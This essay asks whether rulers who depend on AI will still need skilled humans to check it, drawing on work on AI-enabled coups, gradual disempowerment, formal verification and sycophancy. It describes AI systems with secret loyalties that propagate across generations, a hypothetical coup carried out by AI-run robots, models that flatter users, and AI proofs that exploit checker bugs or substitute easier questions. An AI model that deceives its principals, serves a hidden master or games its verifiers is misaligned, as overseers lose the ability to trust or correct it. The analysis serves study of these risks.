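# Whether rulers who rely on AI will still need skilled people to check it

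## The claim that rulers will still need people to check their AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of the work that governments, armies and companies now pay people to do. Several writers worry about the political effects as much as the unemployment. They argue that rulers have treated ordinary people tolerably in large part because they needed them, and that a ruler who gets income, soldiers and administrators from machines needs them much less. One reply is that this ruler would still need trained people to check whether the machines are right and honest. The *verification argument* starts from that reply and concludes that most people would keep their value to the powerful. A "ruler" here can be an autocrat, an elected government or the head of a large institution such as a company.

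### What rulers have needed people for

The plainest thing a state needs from its people is money. A state that depends on taxing its people's work collects more when they produce more, which gives it a selfish reason to build schools, roads and courts. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. It needs officials, who have some discretion in applying its rules. And it needs a good deal of consent, because no government can force every citizen to comply all the time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that needs like these pushed states to fund public education and extend political rights. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly for the history and the political scientist Margaret Levi for the point about consent.

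Autocrats have a milder form of the same problem. A totalitarian state can ignore public opinion for a long time, but it needs people to staff its secret police. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the upheavals that very fast AI progress could bring, cites the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors for the point that a dictator relies on a coalition of supporters, who can desert.

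Some states already escape part of this dependence. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi stressed in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) that this income comes from abroad, so it can sustain an economy without a strong productive sector at home. Only a few people help generate it, and most only distribute or spend it. Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of state revenue from oil, fits the definition well. Norway, at about 30%, often appears on lists of rentier states but fits the definition loosely. These two oil states have treated their people very differently.

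### Three accounts of how AI could end the need

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build on the idea of the rentier state in their 2025 essay series The Intelligence Curse. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, would resemble oil more than the steam engine. It would take immense capital to produce, and a few AI developers, governments and makers of chips, robots and electricity would control it. Whoever controlled it could collect the income without needing other people to earn it. Schooling a child would then bring a government no future taxes, and training a graduate would bring a company no future profits, so neither would have a reason to pay for it. Drago and Laine call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the *intelligence curse*. People who could not sell their work would also lose most of their *bargaining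 power*, the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil. An oil state still hires people to run its ministries and its army, but AI could take over those jobs too. Oil, unlike AI, also runs out eventually, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process, in which nobody needs to seize power. They use "alignment" for how far a system, such as an AI model or a society, satisfies what people want. People keep economies, cultures and states aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems run on human labour and thought and collapse if they fail people too badly. AI erodes implicit alignment through ordinary competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses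 business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in its army and administration falls behind a rival that replaces them with AI. Explicit alignment then weakens too. Politicians still win elections, but AI systems advise on the laws, draft them and interpret them. Fixing one problem can also cause another. If a government taxes AI profits and hands out the money, people can eat, but they then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment and think it could become irreversible.

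Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about deliberate seizures of power. The starting point of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which they wrote for that research organisation, is that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". A coup today needs soldiers who will go along with it, and the likelihood that they won't has protected many governments. AI could remove this protection by several routes:

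- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person.
- Developers could give systems a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than their apparent principal (the person or body they officially work for). Each generation of systems could then build the same loyalty into the next.
- A few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design or hacking.

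Coup plotters would not have to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power while other forces stayed out of it. Strikes afterwards might achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who helped with the coup.

These works differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect it to be governments and companies living on AI income, while Forethought fears it will be a small group or a single person. Kulveit and colleagues think power may pass to AI-run systems that nobody really steers. All of them hold that people lose much of their influence once the powerful can do without their work. According to the verification argument, the powerful will always need that work. Whether this is true matters most to the subjects of an autocrat, who have little to bargain with besides their work and the threat of revolt.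 People in a democracy can also vote, though Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes alone would count for much.

Drago and Laine do consider a related objection, that some jobs might survive because the public wants a human to do them. Most parents, for example, would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that this preference won't help when nobody powerful has a reason to fund the school. Their reply wouldn't apply to people who check AI, because the demand for them would come from the ruler, who has the money.

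### The five premises

*Verification* means finding out whether an AI output is correct and serves the purpose of the person who asked for it. A *checker* is a trained person whose job is to verify AI outputs. Suppose a defence minister asks an AI system to rank the bids for a radar network. A checker has to catch errors in the ranking, such as a miscalculated radar range, and also notice if it is slanted towards a bidder with ties to the company that trained the system.

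The argument runs as follows:

1. A ruler who acts on AI outputs loses much if they are wrong or slanted.
2. Machines and outcomes alone cannot do the checking. (Outcomes are the later events that show whether a judgement was right, such as whether the radar works.)
3. Trained people can do it.
4. It takes many of them, or a broad educated population to draw them from.
5. Because the ruler needs them, checkers have bargaining power, and this power also protects everyone else.

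The conclusion is that most people do not become *economically superfluous*. People are economically superfluous if their labour adds nothing that the powerful need or would pay for.

Forethought illustrates the loss in premise 1 with an invented scenario. The head of a centralised US AI project has his systems plant a secret loyalty to him in every later generation. No outside organisation can detect it, and the military deploys the systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, combat robots surround the White House. That president would have benefited greatly from checkers who could have found the loyalty in time. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the related point that AI agents in authoritarian states might break the law or act against the regime, which cannot deter them with punishment as it deters citizens.

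*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) defends something close to premise 2. It argues that an AI system checking its own work cannot detect the errors it makes consistently, and that even a perfect self-check would leave no person who understood the result and took responsibility for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go further and treat the human capacity to verify as the scarce resource of an AI economy, which also assumes premise 3.

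Premise 4 has two versions. In the first, checking takes so much work that the ruler employs a large share of the population to do it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict something similar, that controlling AI will take up a growing share of human jobs. In the second, the ruler employs fairly few checkers but cannot tell in advance who will be good at the work. For example, a state that wants a thousand excellent physicists has to teach mathematics to a great many six-year-olds. Most people would then matter to the ruler as pupils and parents of pupils, and the ruler would keep some of the incentive to fund schools that Drago and Laine expect to vanish.

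Premise 5 also contains two claims. The first is familiar from labour markets. Drago and Laine point out that Silicon Valley companies have paid for their engineers' meals and laundry because engineers were scarce and could leave for a competitor. The second claim is that the protection spreads to others. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about security forces. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because the soldiers and police might turn on it or let others do so. Checkers might shield their relatives and neighbours in the same way.

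Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Its five premises draw on separate work in AI oversight, economics and political science, and some of the writers who accept one part of the argument expect the opposite outcome. *Algorithmic A-Legality* questions whether machines will be loyal, but still predicts that authoritarian states will face a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists reasons why power might stay spread out even with advanced AI. The list does not include a need for human checkers, but it does include distrust of AI. People who doubt that AI will pursue the goals they set might deploy less of it, and someone planning a power grab might hold back in case the AI turned on them.

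### How the premises come apart

Each premise can fail while the ones before it hold, and the consequences depend a good deal on which one fails.

A dictator who fears bad advice might find that ten experts can check everything that matters. Premises 1 to 3 would then all be true, and the ten experts would probably live well, but nobody else would benefit unless finding ten such people took a large school system. A company head with the same fear might buy a second AI system from a rival developer to check the first. If the second system can do the checking, premise 2 is false and the company head hires no human checkers.

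Premise 3 fails in an odder way. If neither machines nor people can do the checking, the ruler must either trust the AI blindly or not use it. A ruler who doesn't use it still needs clerks and soldiers, but only to do their old jobs, so the verification argument adds no further reason to think they will be needed.

The number in premise 4 matters for power as well as for employment. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine retell a historical case from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and co-authors. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have them, and power became centralised. Iron later armed a much larger part of the population. In their account, massed infantry then replaced the elite, power spread out again and economic inequality fell. Rulers needed fighters in both periods, and a ruler who needs people to check AI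 could likewise depend on a small elite or on a much larger group.

Even a need for very many checkers would not settle premise 5. The nearest formal treatment, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), models bargaining between humans and AI. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human cooperation. If the AI does not care about people and they cannot harm it, it will give them at most a share 1 − θ of the resources, because it gains no more than that from their cooperation. At θ = 1 it gives them nothing. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, people bargain with whoever controls it, so the model can also describe a ruler. In that case, 1 − θ is the share of productivity the ruler would lose without checkers.

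That share is only a ceiling. Mohseni proves that if the stronger side can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets no more than it would have got had bargaining failed. This holds however much the stronger side depends on the input, because the groups undercut one another. So a ruler could depend heavily on checking and still pay each checker very little, if one trained person is as good as the next. The result would not apply to checkers who bargained as a single body and so controlled the whole supply, but their gains would not automatically extend to anyone else. In an example that Mohseni computes, a small group that controls what the AI depends on stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent of humans. The rest of the population needs the AI to care about them well before that point. If it doesn't, their fate depends on how the small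 group treats them.

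## What can be checked, and what it takes to check it

Premise 2 of the verification argument is that machines and outcomes alone cannot check AI outputs, and premise 3 is that trained people can. Each premise holds for some questions and fails for others. Premise 2 fails for some mathematical proofs, because a computer can confirm them even if no mathematician has read them. A ruler who signs a twenty-year treaty on an AI's advice may never find out whether the advice was good, and it is unclear whether an expert could have told him beforehand.

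### Four things a checker can establish

Suppose the defence minister from the earlier example now has his ranking of radar bids. A checker could ask four questions about it:

- Is it correct? The AI may have miscalculated a radar's range.
- Does it answer the question the minister meant? He may want protection from low-flying drones, while the AI ranked the radars by how far they see at high altitude.
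- Was the process sound? An AI that copied an old ranking might still have put the right bid on top, but only by luck.
- Does the system serve the minister? It may have ranked these bids fairly and still be ready to favour its developer's business partners when more money is at stake.

Settling one of these questions can leave the others open. Loyalty is especially hard to judge from a system's outputs, because a system with a secret loyalty has good reason to answer honestly until lying would serve that loyalty. Checking for loyalty requires studying the system itself or how its developer trained it.

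The less a ruler can check an AI's output directly, the more the process behind it and the AI's loyalty matter. It makes no difference whether a loyal machine wrote a proof if the proof is valid, but when nobody can test a piece of strategic advice, the ruler has little to judge it by except where it came from.

Machines can check some facts about where an output came from. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Without such a proof, a ministry that sends its questions to a company's servers can't tell whether the company, or an intruder, has swapped in a different model. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), but running the model so that it can be checked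 takes roughly 72 times as much chip time. A minister who used a model to rank bids would then know which model had ranked them, but not whether it reasons well or favours anyone.

### When checking is easier than producing

If checking always took as much skill and time as doing the work, a ruler would gain little by giving the work to AI and having people check it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), points out that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Sudoku is a standard example. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, because the obvious way to check is to add them again. Confirming every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

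Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of his post, lists his five conditions for easy verification: the task has an objective answer, a check takes seconds, a checker can test many answers at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check grades answers on a scale rather than just pass or fail. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing, for example, an answer key or a set of software tests. If Wei is right, AI will be best at the work for which a ruler least needs human checkers.

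Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in a great many areas. Buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build, and employers can judge staff in far less time than the staff spend working. His most interesting evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree on about 63% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both could accept the same bad paper.

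Leike names some exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Work by someone trying to fool the checker may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. And a checker who suspects a program contains a trap can't safely run it, so rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the trap.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that verification is usually hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most of the goods in his house, from the fridge to the flip-flops, are worse than they need to be, in ways he would discover only by researching them in depth. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers gain nothing by fixing the faults. He expects delegation to AI to go wrong in the same way. By Wentworth's account, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks that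 verification is generally easy and that delegation therefore works.

Christiano has replied to Wentworth that a checker doesn't have to catch everything. A decent chance of catching each fault is often enough to make delegation worthwhile, and the checker can send back any work he can't follow. A fault that is very hard to find may be easy to recognise once somebody points it out. For instance, someone who reports a security hole in a program can prove it exists by breaking in. Wentworth answers that an opponent will look for exactly the faults that fool the checker. He adds that people would rarely notice when this had worked, so we can learn little from the small number of known cases.

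Much of this disagreement is about how many errors the person delegating can tolerate. A government that lets AI handle ten thousand small purchases can accept checkers who catch half of the bad ones, because it will soon learn which systems to drop. It can't accept checkers who miss half of the errors in the software that controls its missiles.

### Five questions from one ruler

A ruler's questions differ in their *ground truth*, the fact or outcome against which someone can score a judgement. They also differ in *feedback delay*, the time between acting on a judgement and learning whether it was right. Suppose a ruler puts these five to an AI:

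| Question | Ground truth | Feedback delay | Work left for a skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proof that our new cipher is secure hold? | Whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Very short, once the proof is in a formal language | Judging whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Can our air-defence software crash? | Whether any possible input crashes it | Short with a formal proof; otherwise until it crashes, perhaps in a war | Deciding what the proof must cover and may assume |
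| Will next year's harvest fail? | The tonnage that farmers bring in | About a year | Little, if the measurements are honest |
| Is the general plotting against me? | What the general has planned and done | Days to decades, or forever | Investigating the evidence |
| Should we sign this treaty? | How the country fares, compared with how it would have fared without the treaty | Twenty years, and half of the comparison stays invisible | Weighing the reasons |

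### Proofs and software

Some mathematical results are easy to check by hand. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of a differential equation. Anyone who knows calculus can check a solution by substituting it back into the equation, however it was found. A long proof can't be checked this quickly. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, was 129 pages long. Several mathematicians had already spent two months intensively checking the first version before a reviewer found a critical gap in it.

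A proof assistant can check a proof in place of a human reader. Lean, which AI developers use heavily, is a programming language in which an author writes both a theorem and its proof, including the steps that a mathematician would skip as obvious. A small component called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the earlier ones. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, whether or not the author is honest. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if AI systems "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again.

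This now works at a scale that human referees, who can need months for one difficult paper, could not match. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its Claude model wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. OpenAI put its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, fully into Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A month later, OpenAI released 722 mathematical results, many of them with Lean proofs. *722 теоремы от ИИ* (2026) reports that the average problem took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's work.

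The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. The disproof relied on a kernel bug that, according to Lean's release notes (2026), could make the kernel accept any theorem. The developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, as skybrian recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. One defence is to run a proof through several independently written kernels, because disagreements between them expose bugs, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). This defence isn't perfect, since Kumar showed that one proof could exploit different bugs in two kernels at once. Anyone who read his disproof could see that it was a cheat, but in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one party to a bet predicts that a false proof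 will get past both AI and human reviewers within a year. A ruler with a hostile AI should worry about this a little, but he can reduce the risk without extra staff by adding more kernels.

A more lasting difficulty is that Lean checks the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem anyone wanted. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes replace a question with an easier one and prove that instead. Rute (2025) wrote on a forum for Lean users that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, and that merely placing inconsistent variables before the theorem can make a bad proof look believable. For Fermat's theorem, a program called a comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement already in Lean's main mathematical library. This worked because mathematicians had written the statement beforehand, and it fits on one line.

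In other cases, the computer checks only part of what matters. In December 2026 OpenAI released six preprints, totalling about 465 pages, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* explains that the accompanying Lean proof covers the central claim, that the conjecture is false, by a different route from the papers, but does not cover their many other results. Somebody has to know which claims the computer has checked. The ruler's cipher raises a more practical version of this problem. A proof might show that no attacker can recover the key from encrypted messages, while enemy agents recover it by measuring how much power the device uses. The proof would be valid, but a cryptographer would still have to notice that it did not account for power measurements. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right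 Question*, has the human check the question while the verifier checks the answer.

The same methods apply to software. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the process. Many programmers test their software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. Claude turned such tests into mathematical specifications and proved, for 239 entry points, that the software would not fail under the stated conditions. Rocq, an independent proof assistant, checked the proofs, which cover cases that testing easily misses, such as a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes.

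The ruler could learn a good deal about his air-defence software from a proof like this, but only within the proof's assumptions. The October proofs apply to single-threaded programs on one type of processor in a simulated Linux environment. Real air-defence software does many things at once, on hardware that can overheat. It can also run without error and still fire at an airliner. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes serious gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and physical reality. An engineer who understands both radar and software would have to examine all three.

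Anthropic tested how much it helps to know what software is supposed to do, using 21 old bugs in which a program broke a rule it should have followed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, reasoning informally about whether the code was correct, found 8 of the bugs from the code alone and all 21 when the researchers also gave it the rule. This seems to favor human checkers, who can supply the rule, but models are also getting better at working it out. With a different method and only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, because the newer models could recall many of the older bugs. Among the nine bugs that no model recalled, the same three models found none, one and five.

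### Forecasts and track records

Nobody can prove that next year's harvest will fail, but in a year everyone will know. This allows a ruler to judge forecasters without understanding agriculture. A common tool is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Suppose two AI systems forecast crop failure in four provinces:

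| Province | System A | System B | Did the harvest fail? | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| East | 20% | 40% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| South | 70% | 50% | No | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| West | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.14 | 0.17 |

System A does slightly better overall, despite its bad miss in the south. The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster that believes failure is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.30 if it exaggerates and reports 100%.

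Four forecasts are far too few to show which system is better. If one adviser gives an 80% chance to outcomes that happen 80% of the time, and another knows nothing and always answers 50%, the ignorant adviser has a 20% chance of being ahead after one question and about a 3% chance after thirty independent questions. A ruler can get thirty questions in one year by asking about thirty provinces, but a drought that hits them all makes the results less independent and the test less informative.

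Even so, premise 2 looks largely false for forecasts of this sort, since the ruler can check them mostly by comparing them with what happens. The ruler still needs someone to word the questions precisely and measure the harvest honestly. Honest measurement may be harder to get for an autocrat whose provincial officials are afraid to report a bad year than for an elected government with an independent statistics office. A good record also shows only that a system has been accurate on the questions it has already answered. A system that serves someone else could forecast harvests accurately for ten years and then give a deliberately false forecast about an invasion.

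### One-off decisions

Whether the general is plotting a coup has a definite answer, but the ruler may never learn it. If he dismisses the general and no coup follows, he can't tell whether he stopped a plot or ruined a loyal officer. He can still check a harvest forecast after acting on it, because buying grain abroad doesn't change the harvest at home. Known plots are also rare, so the ruler has few cases on which to test the AI. Suppose that 2 of his 200 generals are plotting, and that the AI flags 95% of plotters and 5% of loyal generals. It would flag about twelve generals, about ten of them loyal. The ruler couldn't work this out, because he would have no reliable way to measure the two percentages.

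Trained investigators could help here, though they would be more useful for checking an accusation than for confirming that there is no plot. If the AI names a secret meeting and a bank transfer, an investigator can look for witnesses and ask the bank. This fits Christiano's point that some faults are easy to recognise once somebody has found them. If the AI reports that there is no plot, the investigator would have to search everywhere to be sure, while any plotters tried to stay hidden. The investigator also has to consider that the AI may have forged the evidence.

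Neither a proof nor a track record is available for the treaty. A proof would need a formal statement of what is good for the country, and nobody has one. Wentworth makes the same point about buying a fridge. Even a valid proof that one model was best for him would be useless, he says, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. A track record would need something like the thirty independent cases above, and a government doesn't sign thirty comparable treaties and then wait twenty years for the results. The results would also be hard to interpret, because they depend on many people and events besides the advice to sign. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. If the product fails, a worker who made one connector can't tell, even afterwards,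 whether he did his job properly.

The ruler could ask the AI for forecasts that come due sooner, such as whether exports to the treaty partner will rise within two years, and score those. He would learn something about its competence, but not how to weigh trade against security, or the next two years against the following eighteen. He could also test the AI on old treaties whose effects historians already know. But the AI has probably read those historians, so a good answer might come from memory, as with the old software bugs.

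AI developers have run into a similar obstacle in their own research. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success, despite working on them for much of 2025. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that trustworthy AI advisers will help governments cooperate, but concedes it might be too hard to check that their policy advice is wise.

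Premise 2 therefore looks strongest for decisions like the treaty, at least where the "machines" are proof checkers and scoring rules rather than other AI systems. Premise 3 is least certain for these same decisions. A trained person can read the AI's reasons and may well find mistakes in them. But the ruler can't score either that person or the AI on treaties, so he has no direct way to tell which of his checkers are good.

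## Why a ruler would want AI advice checked

Premise 1 of the verification argument is that a ruler loses much by acting on AI outputs that are wrong or slanted. This seems plainly true of elected leaders and company heads, because voters or shareholders can remove them when their policies fail. It is less clearly true of autocrats, because they can survive many mistakes by force and some prefer flattery to accurate news.

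### The dictator's dilemma

People who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear, so he can't know who really supports him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. According to the ancient biographer Suetonius, after Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had for playing the lyre and his Greek dinner guests begged him to sing, he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music.

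The more people have to fear from a ruler, the less he can learn from their praise. Wintrobe concluded that the more powerful a dictator becomes, the more reason he has to be afraid. Wintrobe (2001) adds that, because of this insecurity, a dictator finds repression alone is not enough.

A more recent victim was Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist leader of Romania. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 to condemn unrest in another city. Party officials had gathered the crowd and he expected it to cheer, but it jeered. He was dead within four days.

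Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to find out when a ruler gets caught like this. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always sees signs of public support. An unpopular one sees them with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. If the ruler began with a probability p of being popular, then after seeing support he should revise it to

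p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 40%. In a mild regime where q is 10%, a cheering crowd raises the ruler's estimate to 87%. In a harsh regime where q is 90%, a cheering crowd raises his estimate only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing from it.

The ruler can then mobilise his security forces, which is costly but in the model always keeps him in power. Or he can do nothing, in which case he falls if he is unpopular and the opposition challenges him. Repression makes mobilising cheaper, because the security forces are already on the payroll. A very repressive ruler therefore mobilises every time and never finds out whether he needed to. Moderately repressive rulers are the ones caught off guard, because fear has made their information unreliable but mobilising on suspicion alone still costs them too much.

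The model has no truthful adviser, but adding one shows roughly what the truth would be worth. Set the value of holding power at 1, and suppose that mobilising costs the harsh ruler 0.1. He always pays this, and a perfectly informed adviser would save him the money in the 43% of cases where he is popular, a gain of about 0.04. Now take a middling regime where q is 60% and mobilising costs 0.5. This ruler does better to gamble on being popular and not mobilise, but if the opposition challenges him, he loses everything 47% of the time. An adviser who told him when to mobilise would save him half the value of power in each of those cases, a gain of about 0.24. With these invented numbers, the truth is worth more than five times as much to the middling ruler as to the harsh one.

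So repression can partly replace information. If AI makes repression cheaper, for example by replacing soldiers who need wages, a ruler might care less whether his advisers are right about public opinion. He would still need to know about harvests, rival generals and foreign armies, which the model leaves out.

Some autocrats have less trouble finding out what their subjects think. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) contrasts twentieth-century dictators who ruled by terror with more recent autocrats, many of whom rely less on fear. Their subjects have less reason to hide their views. Other rulers hold elections that the opposition has some chance of winning, or run opinion polls whose results only officials may see.

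### An adviser with nothing to fear

AI might seem to solve the dilemma, because a language model has no career or family that a ruler could threaten. The historian Yuval Harari considered the concentration of information in one place the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, and in 2018 he predicted that AI could turn it into an advantage.

But AI advisers can flatter too. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In *Science*, Cheng and co-authors (2026) compared AI models with people who answered the same requests for personal advice. The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often. In further experiments, participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were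 right and more eager to keep using it. Being clever may not protect a user. According to United Nations University, Kartik Chandra and colleagues showed mathematically in a February 2026 paper that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion.

The same thing could happen in democratic institutions. Police forces and prosecutors already buy AI tools that summarise case files and suggest leads. Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, worries that investigators will favour tools that confirm their suspicions, and that prosecutors' tools will overlook evidence that helps the defence. He doesn't measure how often either problem occurs, but a police chief who reads only the summaries would have trouble noticing them.

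Agreeable advice can still improve decisions. In the experiments of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning before they consulted an AI. The AI's advice disproportionately favored their leaning, but on average it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, apparently because it also contained useful information. This convergence was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks. Participants moved significantly further apart in only one, which could easily be chance. Cheng's participants were discussing their own quarrels, where people badly want to be right. A ruler asking whether he was right to dismiss his brother may be like them, but when he asks about grain imports he may be more like the participants whose views converged.

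*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and gives weight both to accuracy and to how well off that person feels. The AI therefore has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe. Naive users take the tilted advice at face value. Sophisticated users correct for the tilt, but they still learn less than they would from a neutral adviser, because the AI in the model also makes its messages depend less on the facts. A ruler who knew that an AI always understated the risk of unrest by ten percentage points could add the ten points back, but could not recover information that the AI had left out of its messages.

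In the same model, better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. This gives human experts a value that premise 1 doesn't cover, because a ruler who had learned from them would get better advice from his AI even before they caught any errors. However, the AI would have to recognise how well informed he was, and he could perhaps learn as much from a second AI.

Egorov and Sonin had citizens in mind, and rulers differ from citizens in ways that can make the distortion less or more harmful. A ruler with his own AI project can have it trained to be blunt, which a citizen can't. He also has ministries and spies, so he is better informed than the public on most subjects. An autocrat's own popularity may be an exception. In the model, the distortion does most harm when what people want to believe differs from what they already believe. This is the position of Wintrobe's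 dictator, who wants to be loved and suspects that he isn't.

A ruler can also test an AI for flattery far more easily than he can test a minister, and the AI could well be more candid. He can ask it a question without revealing who he is, or have an aide ask on behalf of an imaginary rival. Egorov and Sonin suggest testing more systematically by varying the user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently and seeing how the advice changes. This can reveal how strongly the advice responds to the facts, even if the tester can't change those facts. The test would need a few people who understand the method, or just a script that sends the questions.

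### Data spoiled by fear

Even an AI that doesn't flatter the ruler can learn from people who do. Farrell (2023) makes this point in reply to Harari in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, arguing that officials whose careers depend on a statistic will manipulate it and that AI can't solve what is basically a political problem. Farrell's main evidence is a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* includes the study's abstract, which describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in which repression makes people hide their opinions, leaving less information in the data that trains AI and making the AI worse at repression.

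Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. He scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, so his experiment resembled what real censors do. He found that AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before. Its accuracy dropped further in a crisis, when people start saying what they think and the government most needs it to work. Giving the AI more censored posts barely helped, but giving it Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could speak more freely, improved it significantly.

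The Twitter result weakens the dilemma as an argument for human checkers, because a censor can download much of the missing information. Farrell notes that this has limits, since people abroad don't talk quite as people in China would if they were free to. People also keep inventing ways around the censors. Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions homophones, puns and euphemisms, which an AI has to learn as they appear.

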